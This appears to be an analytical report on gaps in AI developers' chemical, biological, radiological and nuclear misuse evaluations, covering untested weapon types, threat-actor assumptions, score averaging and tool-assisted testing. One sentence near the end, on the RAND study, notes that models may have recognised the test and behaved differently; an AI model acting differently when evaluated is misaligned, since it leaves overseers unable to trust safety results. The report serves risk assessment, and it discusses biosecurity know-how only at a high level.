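Governments have done some of the missing testing in private. In May 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reported testing several models on more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions. Keeping questions private lets evaluators ask about more sensitive topics and prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also means outsiders can't check which classes of chemical agent the questions cover.

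### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Neither OpenAI nor Reflection has a category for radiological or nuclear weapons in its latest assessment. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Reflection assesses biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

OpenAI used to publish radiological and nuclear tests. Its system card for deep research, a tool launched in February 2025, included 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 on radiological and nuclear weapons. The company warned that it had used no classified information and so could not assess some steps in making a weapon. It said a full assessment would require the US Department of Energy's involvement. In April 2025, OpenAI removed radiological and nuclear risks from the capabilities it tracks and made them a subject for further research.

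US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, even if someone outside government produces it, so private evaluators cannot freely write realistic questions on the subject or keep an answer key. They don't face this legal obstacle in biology, where much of the sensitive information is in published papers and evaluators decide for themselves what to leave out.

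According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic ran no radiological or nuclear evaluations itself and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency had been testing Anthropic's models under a partnership that began in February 2024. It gave Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic did not publish, so the number of test items, the materials covered and the models' scores are not public.

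Secrecy explains the lack of nuclear tests better than the lack of radiological ones. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it does not depend on secret bomb designs. Radioactive materials also have many uses in medicine and industry, and much of the science is public. An assessment that groups the two weapon types may therefore leave out radiological tests for a reason that applies mainly to nuclear weapons.

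The latest published assessments of two models compare as follows.

| Weapon type | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Reflection, Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Rated High; separate evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds | Rated Limited; seven test sets and a trial with 20 people |
| Chemical | Shares the biological rating; no threshold evaluations under a chemical heading | Rated Limited; one set of 408 questions and an outside assessment |
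| Radiological and nuclear | Not a tracked category | Not a risk category |

The two companies' ratings use different scales. OpenAI defines High by the help a model could give a novice, whereas Reflection's Limited means that Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. Beam could therefore be capable of giving dangerous help and still be rated Limited if existing open-weight models were just as capable.

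### The objection to using a pandemic virus as a proxy

In their *Time* essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that this concentration is dangerous. They say that developers and their advisers have fixated on a single threat, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and so pay too little attention to groups and states and leave out most types of weapon.

They argue mainly that each kind of weapon needs its own tests. Making a chemical weapon, an improvised explosive or a biological agent that does not spread between people involves different steps from making a pandemic virus, so someone attempting it would need different materials and different help from a model. A test built around the steps for such a virus would not show whether the model could give that help. They add that the weapons considered less serious could still kill many people and are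 more likely to be used in an attack.

The published assessments mostly support Hersman and Nelson's complaint that companies publish pandemic tests without detailing whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. Reflection has since published a chemical result, but neither its assessment nor OpenAI's has a separate category for explosives. The criticism is less accurate for non-transmissible biological agents, because general laboratory questions and the DNA tasks in ABC-Bench are relevant to some of them, though viruses receive most of the attention.

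Reflection's figures also provide a small check on the claim about proxies. Beam and another open model, GLM-5.3, scored almost the same on advanced biology, at 37.9% and 37.5%, but GLM-5.3 scored 78.2% on chemistry, nearly 16 points more than Beam. A developer using the biology result as a proxy for chemistry would have missed that difference. Part of the gap may come from the way Reflection ran the two tests, which used different formats and scoring methods.

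Hersman and Nelson's second argument is that lesser attacks can give warning of greater ones. Someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a biological one, and safeguards that react only to pandemic threats would miss the warning. Hersman and Nelson give no example of this. The argument is also in some tension with their first, because if the technical steps are so different, an attacker would learn little about viruses from working on chemicals. The attacker would have to be rehearsing more general skills, such as evading export controls or hiding purchases, which they do mention.

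The case of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo is a clearer reason to test several weapon types. The group tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, then released a chemical agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Attackers may choose the weapon they can manage over the one that could do the most harm, so a model that is useless for an attacker's first choice of weapon might still help with the second.

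To close the gap, Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearances combine government intelligence with companies' data and knowledge about their models and how people use them. Such partnerships would be most useful for nuclear weapons, where secrecy prevents companies from testing alone. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of public chemical tests, because WMDP includes 408 chemistry questions written without sensitive material.

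### Whether severity justifies the concentration on biology

Defenders of the present approach can reply that evaluators have limited money and few qualified experts, so they should begin with the scenario that could kill millions. A chemical or radiological attack harms people near where it happens, and the harm depends on how much material the attacker releases, but a virus that spreads from person to person isn't limited in these ways. Anthropic made this kind of argument for running no chemical evaluations in 2025, and Reflection chose a high-consequence pandemic pathogen for its trial.

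This is a good reason to test pandemic threats first. If two scenarios are equally likely and one would be a thousand times as deadly, an hour spent testing the deadlier one will usually do more to prevent harm. The case for prioritizing pandemic threats weakens as biological testing grows, because an eighth biology test set will probably reveal less than a second chemistry set. It also depends on how likely each attack is, and Hersman and Nelson think less deadly attacks are more probable.

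Severity does not justify inferring that a model is safe in a domain that no one has tested. Suppose, purely for illustration, that evaluators see a 20% chance that a model could meaningfully help with a pandemic virus and the same chance for a chemical weapon. They run a perfect biological test and the model fails it, so the chance for the virus falls to zero. What happens to the chemical estimate depends on how closely the two abilities go together:

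- If they are unrelated, the chemical estimate stays at 20%.
- If half of the chemical 20% consists of cases in which the model could also help with a virus, the test rules out that half. The remaining 10 percentage points are now a share of the 80% of cases in which the model fails the biological test, so the estimate falls to 12.5%.
- If a model that can help with chemical weapons can always help with viruses too, the estimate falls to zero.

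The calculation does not include the number of people each weapon could kill. That number affects how much harm a mistake would cause, but not whether the model has the ability.

If a pandemic virus is harder to make than other weapons, a model's failure to help with the virus is weak evidence that it cannot help with the easier weapons. Success with the virus would be a stronger reason for concern about the others, at least where the skills overlap.

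The missing chemical tests therefore matter less for OpenAI's High rating than for Reflection's Limited one. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical capabilities together. If the biological evidence led it to apply safeguards to both, the chemical tests it did not run could only have supported a precaution it had already taken. They would still matter for the Critical threshold, which the model had not reached. Reflection concluded that Beam's chemical risk was limited and released the model's weights, which it cannot recall. That conclusion depends on the 408 questions and the outside assessment, and Reflection's much more extensive biological evidence does little to support it.

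## Which threat actors the tests represent

The tests also represent different attackers, and how dangerous a model is depends on who uses it. Making a weapon takes information, practical skill, equipment, money and time. An AI model mainly supplies information, so how much an answer helps depends on what the attacker lacks.

How much a model's answer helps depends on the threat actor. If a model explains why a routine laboratory culture keeps failing, a novice who might otherwise have given up could continue. A state programme would learn nothing from the same answer, because its staff deal with such failures every week. A suggestion for an original change to a protein would be more useful to a state laboratory, which can make and test the protein, than to a novice, who has no way to do either.

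A benchmark score measures whether the model's answer was right, but not whether the person asking already knew it or could act on it.

### The lean towards sophisticated threats

Ackerman and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks such as WMDP concentrate on sophisticated biological threats and neglect simpler ones. A state that wants to modify an organism already has trained staff and would ask detailed questions about recent techniques. A small extremist cell would probably choose a less demanding agent and ask basic questions about how to obtain or produce it. The main risk with the cell is that a model helps it get any usable weapon, while the risk with the state is more that a model helps it produce weapons on an industrial scale or develop new agents.

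The argument for counting low-skill actors is that they are more likely than highly capable ones to attempt a biological attack, stand to gain more from a model because they start with less, and can still cause substantial harm. An uplift trial can check whether they gain more from a model. Whether they are more likely to attack is harder to test, because the evidence is a short history of rare attacks.

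Ackerman and colleagues' own benchmark only partly corrects the lean, because they dropped questions whose answers are easy to find by searching, and beginners are the people most likely to need those answers. They accept that a model would also provide uplift if it found public information much faster than a person could, but without these questions the benchmark will miss some of that help.

Testing for low-skill attackers also makes it harder to decide what to do about a bad result. These attackers may ask the same questions as harmless beginners, so a developer that blocks those questions will also block students. An expert's questions about an unusual technique come from a smaller group of people, whom a developer might be able to vet.

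### Actor levels in developers' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for help to novices and a higher one for help to more capable attackers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which covers only known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so help counts even if other recent AI models already provide it.

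A model reaches the Critical threshold if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It also reaches the threshold if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention, in which case the attacker's own skill hardly matters.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its lower threshold, CB-1, refers to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees, and to known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

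Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. A model reaches this threshold if it would enable the team to design and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon's harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

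Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines its CBRN capability levels by the scale of the risk, with a "critical" level for severe risk and a new, lower "tracked" level for significant risk. The previous version, from September 2025, defined its CBRN level by uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", a broader group than novices. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to choose scenarios for that model. It calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain.

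GovAI divides biological attackers into five levels, which help to show whom the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds leave out.

| Attacker | Budget | Thresholds that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree | $10,000 to $1 million | OpenAI High and Anthropic CB-1, for known weapons |
| One to five people with relevant PhDs | $10,000 to $1 million | OpenAI Critical, for novel threats |
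| Group with up to tens of relevant PhDs and a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million | OpenAI Critical and Anthropic CB-2, for novel threats |
| Larger group with purpose-built facilities, possibly linked to a state | $10 million to $1 billion | The same two, though neither mentions states |
| World-class team with state-of-the-art facilities, probably linked to a state | $100 million to $10 billion | The same two, though the team may already employ the scarce specialists |

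Both companies' lower threshold pairs a novice with a known weapon, and their higher threshold pairs experts with a novel weapon. Neither threshold describes a trained scientist who wants a known weapon. A model could help such a scientist past an obstacle but be useless to a novice who lacks laboratory skills. That model would fall below both thresholds.

Trained scientists who use known agents are a realistic kind of attacker. Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom investigators suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, worked with anthrax professionally. Aum Shinrikyo also had trained scientists and pursued known agents.

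States are the other omission. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", but the current policy has no separate weapons threshold for states. It refers instead to a well-resourced team, which could belong to a state or a private group. Defining attackers by resources makes some sense, because states differ enormously. Estimates collected by GovAI put spending on biological weapons at about $30 million for South Africa, $80 million for Iraq and $35 billion for the Soviet Union. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, so the two smaller state programmes were closer in spending to Aum Shinrikyo than to the Soviet programme.

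### Who stands in for the attacker

Evaluators can't recruit real attackers, so they use substitutes. Students and science graduates usually represent novices. Their education may match the threshold's description of a novice, but they take part for pay or out of interest, for a limited number of hours, and they usually can't spend their own money on help or equipment. An attacker might be willing to keep trying for a year. A trial is therefore likely to underestimate what a determined novice could do.

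Other differences work in the opposite direction, because participants in a laboratory trial have a legal, equipped workplace and don't need to hide their purchases or fear arrest. Even if they finish the task, a real novice might fail at a stage that the trial took care of. The net error could therefore be in either direction, and recruiting more participants of the same kind won't correct it.

On most benchmarks, doctoral biologists answer the questions without the model, and their average score becomes the expert baseline. A model that scores above this baseline answers those questions better than the biologists did on average, but showing that experts would achieve more with the model would require an uplift trial with experts. Individual biologists are also poor substitutes for a team, whose members can divide the work and correct each other's mistakes. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes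 a team, so tests of people working alone could underestimate how close a model is to it.

Ackerman and colleagues recruited question writers without biological training, including a doctoral candidate in criminology and terrorism and a master's student in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. Such people are novices in biology but know far more than most about how attackers plan and operate. The team acknowledges assuming that researchers who study adversaries can reasonably imitate their thinking. The writers contributed only questions, so the benchmark does not test whether someone like them could understand or use the answers.

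OpenAI's exercise had the opposite mismatch, because two pandemic experts imitated a novice's prompts. They could recognise a wrong answer that a real novice might follow. The exercise could therefore show what answers a novice might get, but not what a novice would do with them.

Motive is hard to imitate at any level, and it affects both how people use a model and how hard they try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that open malicious intent often suggests an unsophisticated user, because more capable ones make their work look like ordinary research. A test in which the user openly asks for a weapon therefore represents only some attackers. A typical benchmark item also gets a single answer, whereas one researcher in the report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

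### GovAI's estimate for the lone attacker

GovAI, unusually, tries to convert a test result about one kind of attacker into an estimate of real-world risk. This attacker is a "lone wolf", defined as an individual or a group of up to five people who want to cause harm and act without direction from a terrorist organisation or state. The attacker releases a virus, and the release counts as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

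GovAI's model has six parameters: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the effect of obstacles such as detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths. GovAI compares a baseline with a scenario in which an AI model coaches people in laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. The laboratory threshold is met if, in a randomised trial, the AI model causes a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza.

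The table shows GovAI's central assumptions for each group, first in the baseline and then with AI. The last column is the product of these assumptions, which is the expected number of capable people who would try in a year, before allowing for any who are stopped.

| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would try each year, per million | Capable attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
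| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |
| Total | about 220 million | | | 0.017 → 0.190 |

In the baseline, the biologists account for just over half of the capable attempts. With AI, the graduates account for about 70%, and people without a biology PhD account for about 95% of the increase. If these assumptions are right, a trial that recruited only biologists with PhDs would miss nearly all of the added risk.

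The share of biologists who could make a virus rises by 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for the graduates. But the graduates matter more because there are over 130 times as many of them, and because GovAI assumes that AI would double the share who try. Ackerman and colleagues similarly warn that access to a model could make an attack seem more achievable.

GovAI estimates that the annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, after allowing for obstacles and for attacks that fail to spread. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures assume no further safeguards. If AI also helped attackers discover dangerous viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000.

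GovAI's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals run from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to 13% with AI, so they overlap. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their broad agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they might have reached different figures if they had started from their own models instead of reviewing GovAI's. GovAI also set the 10-point rise as a condition of the scenario, and a trial would have to show that a particular model meets it.

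GovAI chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least capable today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. Because GovAI analysed only this narrow pathway, its estimate is closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from a model with these abilities. A developer that treated 1.0% as the total risk would be assuming that all other attackers add no risk.

### When the attacker is a state with facilities

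For nuclear weapons, the most relevant attacker is a government that already has engineers, money and nuclear facilities. A novice with the same information would still lack the nuclear material and the industrial plant. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, analyse this case as a race between technologies that help states develop nuclear weapons and those that help others detect the attempt. In their simulations, AI speeds up the weapons technologies along an S-shaped curve, while detection improves in steps. If detection falls behind, a state has a better chance of getting close to a weapon before anyone notices.

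The results of these simulations show that a test for a state attacker would have to measure different things, but they don't show how much any present model would help, because the growth rates are assumptions. A state might use AI to save specialists' time, replace expertise it can't recruit or make an existing programme harder to detect. A trial with students could not measure any of these effects, and a multiple-choice test of nuclear knowledge would mostly cover facts that the state's engineers already know.

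The current thresholds differ in whether they cover this attacker. Anthropic's earlier novice threshold, recorded in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the threshold it added for state programmes in 2025 both covered all CBRN weapons. Its present weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Google's CBRN domain includes nuclear threats, but OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds do not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet regulatory obligations, does cover CBRN risks in general.

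### Whether to concentrate on novices

The main argument for concentrating on novices is that there are far more science graduates than virologists, so a small increase in what each can do could add many capable people. Novices also depend more on outside help, so a developer's safeguards have a better chance of stopping them, whereas a state that is refused service can hire experts or build its own AI models. Novices are also much easier for evaluators to recruit than specialists.

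The first argument against focusing on novices is that a state programme or a well-funded group could produce more material, or a more dangerous agent, than someone working alone. A small improvement for a few such actors might therefore matter more than a large one for many novices. GovAI's calculation can't settle this because it leaves those actors out. Hersman and Nelson make a related complaint that developers have fixated on the lone virus terrorist.

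Evidence from actual use also suggests that experts are a concern as well as novices. Anthropic published five biological cases from its investigations between December 2025 and August 2026, and all five involved working scientists. At least four had links to state funding, state laboratories or national research programmes. Anthropic had aimed the safeguards on its older models mostly at novices recreating known weapons. In two of the cases, its filters let most of the work through by design because the scientists were studying novel compounds.

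These cases don't show that the scientists were attackers. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and much of the work could have served medicine or public health. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than the published evidence when he called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

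Anthropic selected these cases as notable examples, so readers also can't infer from them whether skilled users are a bigger problem than novices. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In both exercises, it found people with advanced training and institutional support using these models for dual-use work, which a test built around novices does not represent.

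Novices may fail a test because they can't carry out the laboratory work, even if the model's advice is good enough to help someone who can. But an expert may succeed by filling gaps in the advice that would stop a novice.

The right mix of test participants also changes as models improve. Testing novices was most informative when developers did not know whether their models could help novices. Anthropic has since judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 meets its CB-1 threshold, and OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models High. Another novice trial of those models could refine the risk estimate, but the open question under both companies' policies is now whether the models have reached the higher threshold. To answer it, evaluators would need to test people with advanced training, preferably in teams.

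## How missing scenarios make a model look less dangerous

When evaluators leave out a weapon type or a kind of attacker, they usually underestimate what a model can do. The error comes from how they treat the skipped scenarios, how they combine scores, and testing the model without the software an attacker could connect to it. Some omissions can make evaluators overestimate the model instead, such as leaving out an obstacle that it can't help anyone overcome.

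### Untested scenarios counted as failures

If evaluators have not tested a scenario, they do not know whether the model could help with it. The developer still has to decide whether the model is above or below a capability threshold. If the developer decides the model is below, it treats each untested scenario as though the model had tried it and failed. Developers can do this without noticing, since a report that the model failed four tests looks the same whether the threat model contained four scenarios or ten.

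When a model is judged against a threshold, missing scenarios can make it look less dangerous but never more dangerous. The threshold applies to the model's best result across all relevant scenarios, and its best result in the tested scenarios can't be higher than that.

Suppose a threat model has ten scenarios. Evaluators test four and find that an AI model can't help in any of them, but it has a 5% chance of being able to help in each of the other six. If those chances are independent, the probability that it can help in at least one is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). A developer that declares the model safe based on the four tests treats that probability as zero. A model tends to succeed or fail in related scenarios together, which would lower the figure but not eliminate it.

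General benchmarks are an extreme case of missing coverage. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which compares public benchmarks with the risks named in European AI rules, counts only 17 questions on CBRN capabilities, or 0.004% coverage. Its sample evidently excludes specialist tests, since WMDP alone has far more such questions. But a developer that relied on the sampled benchmarks would learn almost nothing about CBRN misuse, whatever its model scored.

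Some developers and research groups list what they left out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) names three untested capabilities: autonomous biological research, the use of specialised biological tools, and general-purpose biological models. It warns that its results may underestimate the risk. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers knowledge and experimental design, and acknowledges that other capabilities could matter too. Readers can then at least mark the missing scenarios as unknown.

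Refusals during a test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested whether 15 models could use specialised software to redesign a viral protein. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refused every task. The team gave these models no score. If it had given them zeros, Claude Opus 4.5 would have looked less capable than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which attempted the tasks and was one of the two best performers.

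*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin. This corrects in the right direction, but nobody can calculate the margin from the test results alone, and it can be too large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that untested tools, users and combinations create uncertainty without proving that a dangerous capability exists. A missing scenario is a reason to widen the range of the estimate, but assuming the worst about every missing scenario would make almost any model look dangerous.

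### Averages that hide a complete task

Even when a test includes a scenario, the overall score can fail to show that the model is dangerous in it. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions on practical know-how, but whose correct answers happen to provide fairly complete instructions for one task. The model looks weak, because guessing would also earn 25% on a test with four options per question. But someone who needed help with only that task could get nearly all of it from the model.

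Suppose a benchmark has 25 questions on each of four tasks. One model correctly answers every question on one task and none on the others. Another answers six or seven on each task. Both score 25%, but only the first can take a user through a whole task. The evaluators had the scores for each task but lost this difference when they averaged them, so adding more questions would not fix the problem.

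In their second example, Ackerman and colleagues compare two models on 100 questions. Model 1 answers 40 correctly and Model 2 answers 50, so Model 2 looks riskier. They then sort the questions into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk. Model 1 gets four right in every group. Model 2 gets all ten right in five groups, which measure qualities such as accuracy and novelty, and none right in the groups that measure potential damage or uplift. Ackerman and colleagues ask which model is the greater risk but do not answer. They credit the researcher John Burden with a similar comparison.

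The answer depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose, extending the original example, that the ten groups are ten steps of a project, and that the share of questions a model answers in each group is its chance of getting the attacker through that step.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Groups answered completely | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Chance of success if the user needs help with all ten steps | about 0.01% | 0% |
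| Chance if the user needs help only with the five steps Model 2 can do | about 1% | 100% |
| Chance if the user needs help only with the other five | about 1% | 0% |

The totals of 40 and 50 don't show how much the danger depends on what the user can already do. Neither model is much use to someone who needs help with every step. Model 2 is far more dangerous in the hands of someone who can already do the steps it fails, while Model 1 is slightly more dangerous in the hands of someone who needs help only with those steps.

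Results from ABLE show how much the choice of summary can matter. Cai and colleagues divided the protein work into eight steps and gave each model ten attempts at each. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score every time on four steps, and on 30% to 60% of attempts at the other four. Its average success rate across the eight steps was 71%. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the eight rates to estimate success on the whole workflow, which gives less than 3%. But if a user could make ten independent attempts at each step and recognise a correct answer, the chance of finishing would be about 94%.

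These three figures come from the same data but are based on different assumptions. The lowest is for one attempt at each step, and the highest is for a user who can tell a good result from a bad one. A trained scientist would probably be closer to the second case than a novice would. All three may be too high for real use, because the team supplied correct inputs for each step and had already installed the software.

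An average score therefore understates the danger when a model's successes form a complete task, and overstates it when they are spread across a chain of steps that the user can't finish. It can also exaggerate an improvement if many of the questions depend on the same skill.

### Parts of an attack outside biology

Biology benchmarks also tend to leave out the operational parts of an attack, such as planning and secrecy. According to Ackerman and colleagues, technical choices can change the practical plan and can themselves change because of practical constraints. A separate test of general security questions would miss those interactions.

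There is little direct evidence for the size of this gap. Ackerman and colleagues report that frontier models gave large amounts of operational help in several of their earlier experiments. Non-disclosure agreements and security concerns prevent them from describing those experiments, so readers cannot check how much the help would have mattered.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises a related concern about AI agents, which may coordinate tasks, manage tools and adapt a plan when circumstances change. This could make a threat easier to carry out even if the underlying science remained just as hard. Scores on a biology benchmark would not change, because the model would know no more biology than before.

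Leaving parts of a misuse scenario out of an evaluation makes a model look less dangerous if the model could help with those parts. This help draws on general planning ability, so a model might be able to give it even if it scores poorly on biology.

### Models tested without specialised tools

Biologists use specialised software for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or designing a new protein. Many of these programs are AI models, and most are difficult to use without training. Evaluators may find that a chat model tested alone can't do the design work, or conclude from testing the specialised program alone that only experts can operate it. Neither test covers a novice who asks the chat model to run the program.

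In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that combining AI agents with biological tools may create capabilities "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation". Agents could lower the expertise needed to use existing tools and help skilled users produce more advanced designs. The Forum therefore calls for developers to test the two together. It based its conclusions on consultations with experts at its member companies and elsewhere, so the brief explains why a gap is likely but does not measure it.

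*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) is a study from RAND, a US research organisation. The team tested seven models, four closed and three open-weight, and wrote 61 questions asking which biological tool would suit a job. Of these, 32 described a function in isolation, and 29 described a design goal that involved some risk. The models answered each question both by choosing from a list of 53 tools and by naming a tool themselves. They could search the web, and the team ran every question three times.

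On the plain questions, many models scored at or near 80% in both formats, and six of the seven scored above 80% when they had the list. On the questions with a design goal, many scores fell to between roughly 30% and 70%. Refusals and content filters account for part of the drop, because the team counted blocked answers as wrong, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the results do not show whether the added context caused the difficulty.

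Lee and colleagues also gave the models two biological tools to operate. They used two proteins for each tool and allowed ten attempts at each version of a task. The models that agreed to try usually took a sensible approach, but a single mistake often spoiled the attempt. Lee and colleagues think a person supervising the work could have corrected many of these mistakes, even without knowing the tool beforehand. Giving the models more biological information did not reliably help, and for one viral protein it made several of them perform worse.

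Lee and colleagues expect two limitations of their study to lead to underestimates of risk, namely that the models received one prompt instead of having a conversation and that nobody tried to get around the refusals. They call the effect of two others undetermined. They tested each tool separately, though real work often uses several in sequence, and the models may have recognised the test and behaved differently. All seven models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

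RAND's study shows that agents can begin to use these tools, but it had no comparison group without tools and no human participants, so it cannot show how much a test of the model alone would miss. DRYLAB-Bench tested models with and without tools, and its average risk score was about a third higher with them. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) makes the same comparison for two models on four ordinary molecular tasks, and both performed better overall with tools. Tools helped most when the models had to estimate a quantity, because some of their errors were extreme without them. The benefit was smaller when the models had to sort molecules into categories.

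These comparisons suggest that testing a model without tools usually underestimates the danger, by an amount that depends on the task. Tools don't always help, but an attacker can keep the ones that do, and evaluators won't see that benefit unless they test with tools.

People and models may also have complementary strengths. Cai and colleagues gave three of their tasks to 11 experts, who were not allowed to use AI assistants. The experts averaged 0.55 out of 1 on planning the work, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both averaged 0.88. The experts matched Claude Sonnet 4 at running the design software, with a score of 0.86, and did better than Gemini 3 Pro. An expert working with a model might do better than either alone, but the study did not test this.

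The same reasoning applies to combinations of AI models. Raman and colleagues warn that testing models individually may produce "disproportionately low measures" of risk. They cite research in which a group of open models working together outperformed single models with extra training. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes four ways to connect a general model to a biological one, including having the general model call the biological model as a tool and having the biological model check the general model's work. Results from testing one arrangement may be a poor guide to the others, so adding tools to an evaluation also adds scenarios to cover.

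### When gaps inflate the estimate

Written tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because they leave out the physical work, where many attackers would fail.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides a biological attack into five stages. It finds that models already provide large gains in information and substantial gains in design, but that the gain across all five stages is low and uncertain. The hardest stage limits the chance of completing all five, so further improvement at an easier stage may raise a benchmark score considerably while barely changing the risk.

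Agents that can use tools do not remove this obstacle. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that such agents are getting better at coordinating long projects but still struggle with hands-on laboratory skill, unclear physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. Neither ABLE nor the RAND study made the proteins designed in it, partly for safety reasons, so neither shows whether any of them would work, and many computer-generated designs fail when someone makes them.

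Comparisons with people can give the same misleading impression. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites results in which a model scored 43.8% on laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 22.1% for experts, and novices with AI did 4.16 times as well on computer-based tasks. The review urges caution because it is unclear how far such results carry over to experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a real laboratory, supports that caution because it found a gap between models' benchmark performance and their usefulness to novices.

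Some written tests are less prone to this problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the Virology Capabilities Test as substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, partly because it tests practical knowledge that people normally learn in the lab. A high score on it is better evidence that a model can give useful laboratory advice, but not evidence that a novice could follow that advice.

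Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability in ways that testing every scenario would not fix. The model may have seen similar questions in training. It may also solve some biological sequence tasks from simple statistics, such as sequence length, without understanding the biology.

### Which way the error runs

Leaving out one of the ways an attacker could succeed generally makes the estimate of a model's danger too low, while leaving out something the attacker must do and the model can't easily help with generally makes it too high.

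An invented example shows how large both errors can be. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of completing the planning with a model's help, then must complete one physical stage. The attacker can try three independent routes through that stage, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 27%, so the chance of completing both stages is about 22%. Evaluators would report 80% if they tested only the planning, and 8% if they tested the planning and one physical route. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* likewise says that two of its five stages have substitute routes, so simply multiplying the stages together understates the risk.

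Most of the scenarios missing from public tests are alternatives open to an attacker, such as choosing a chemical weapon instead of a biological one, or using a model with tools instead of without them. Leaving these out tends to make models look less dangerous. The tests also leave out laboratory work, which an attacker has to do, and that omission makes models look more dangerous. A benchmark can have both kinds of gap, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Bengio and colleagues are likewise unsure of the direction of the error, partly because evaluations mostly test individual tools, while real work may combine several AI systems.

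The size of the error is even harder to judge than its direction. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* says the link between test scores and potential harm is poorly understood, and warns that practical effects may jump once a model passes some level of ability. Coding agents, for example, spread very quickly after they became good enough for ordinary software work. If biology has a similar threshold, a small underestimate just below it could matter more than a large one elsewhere.

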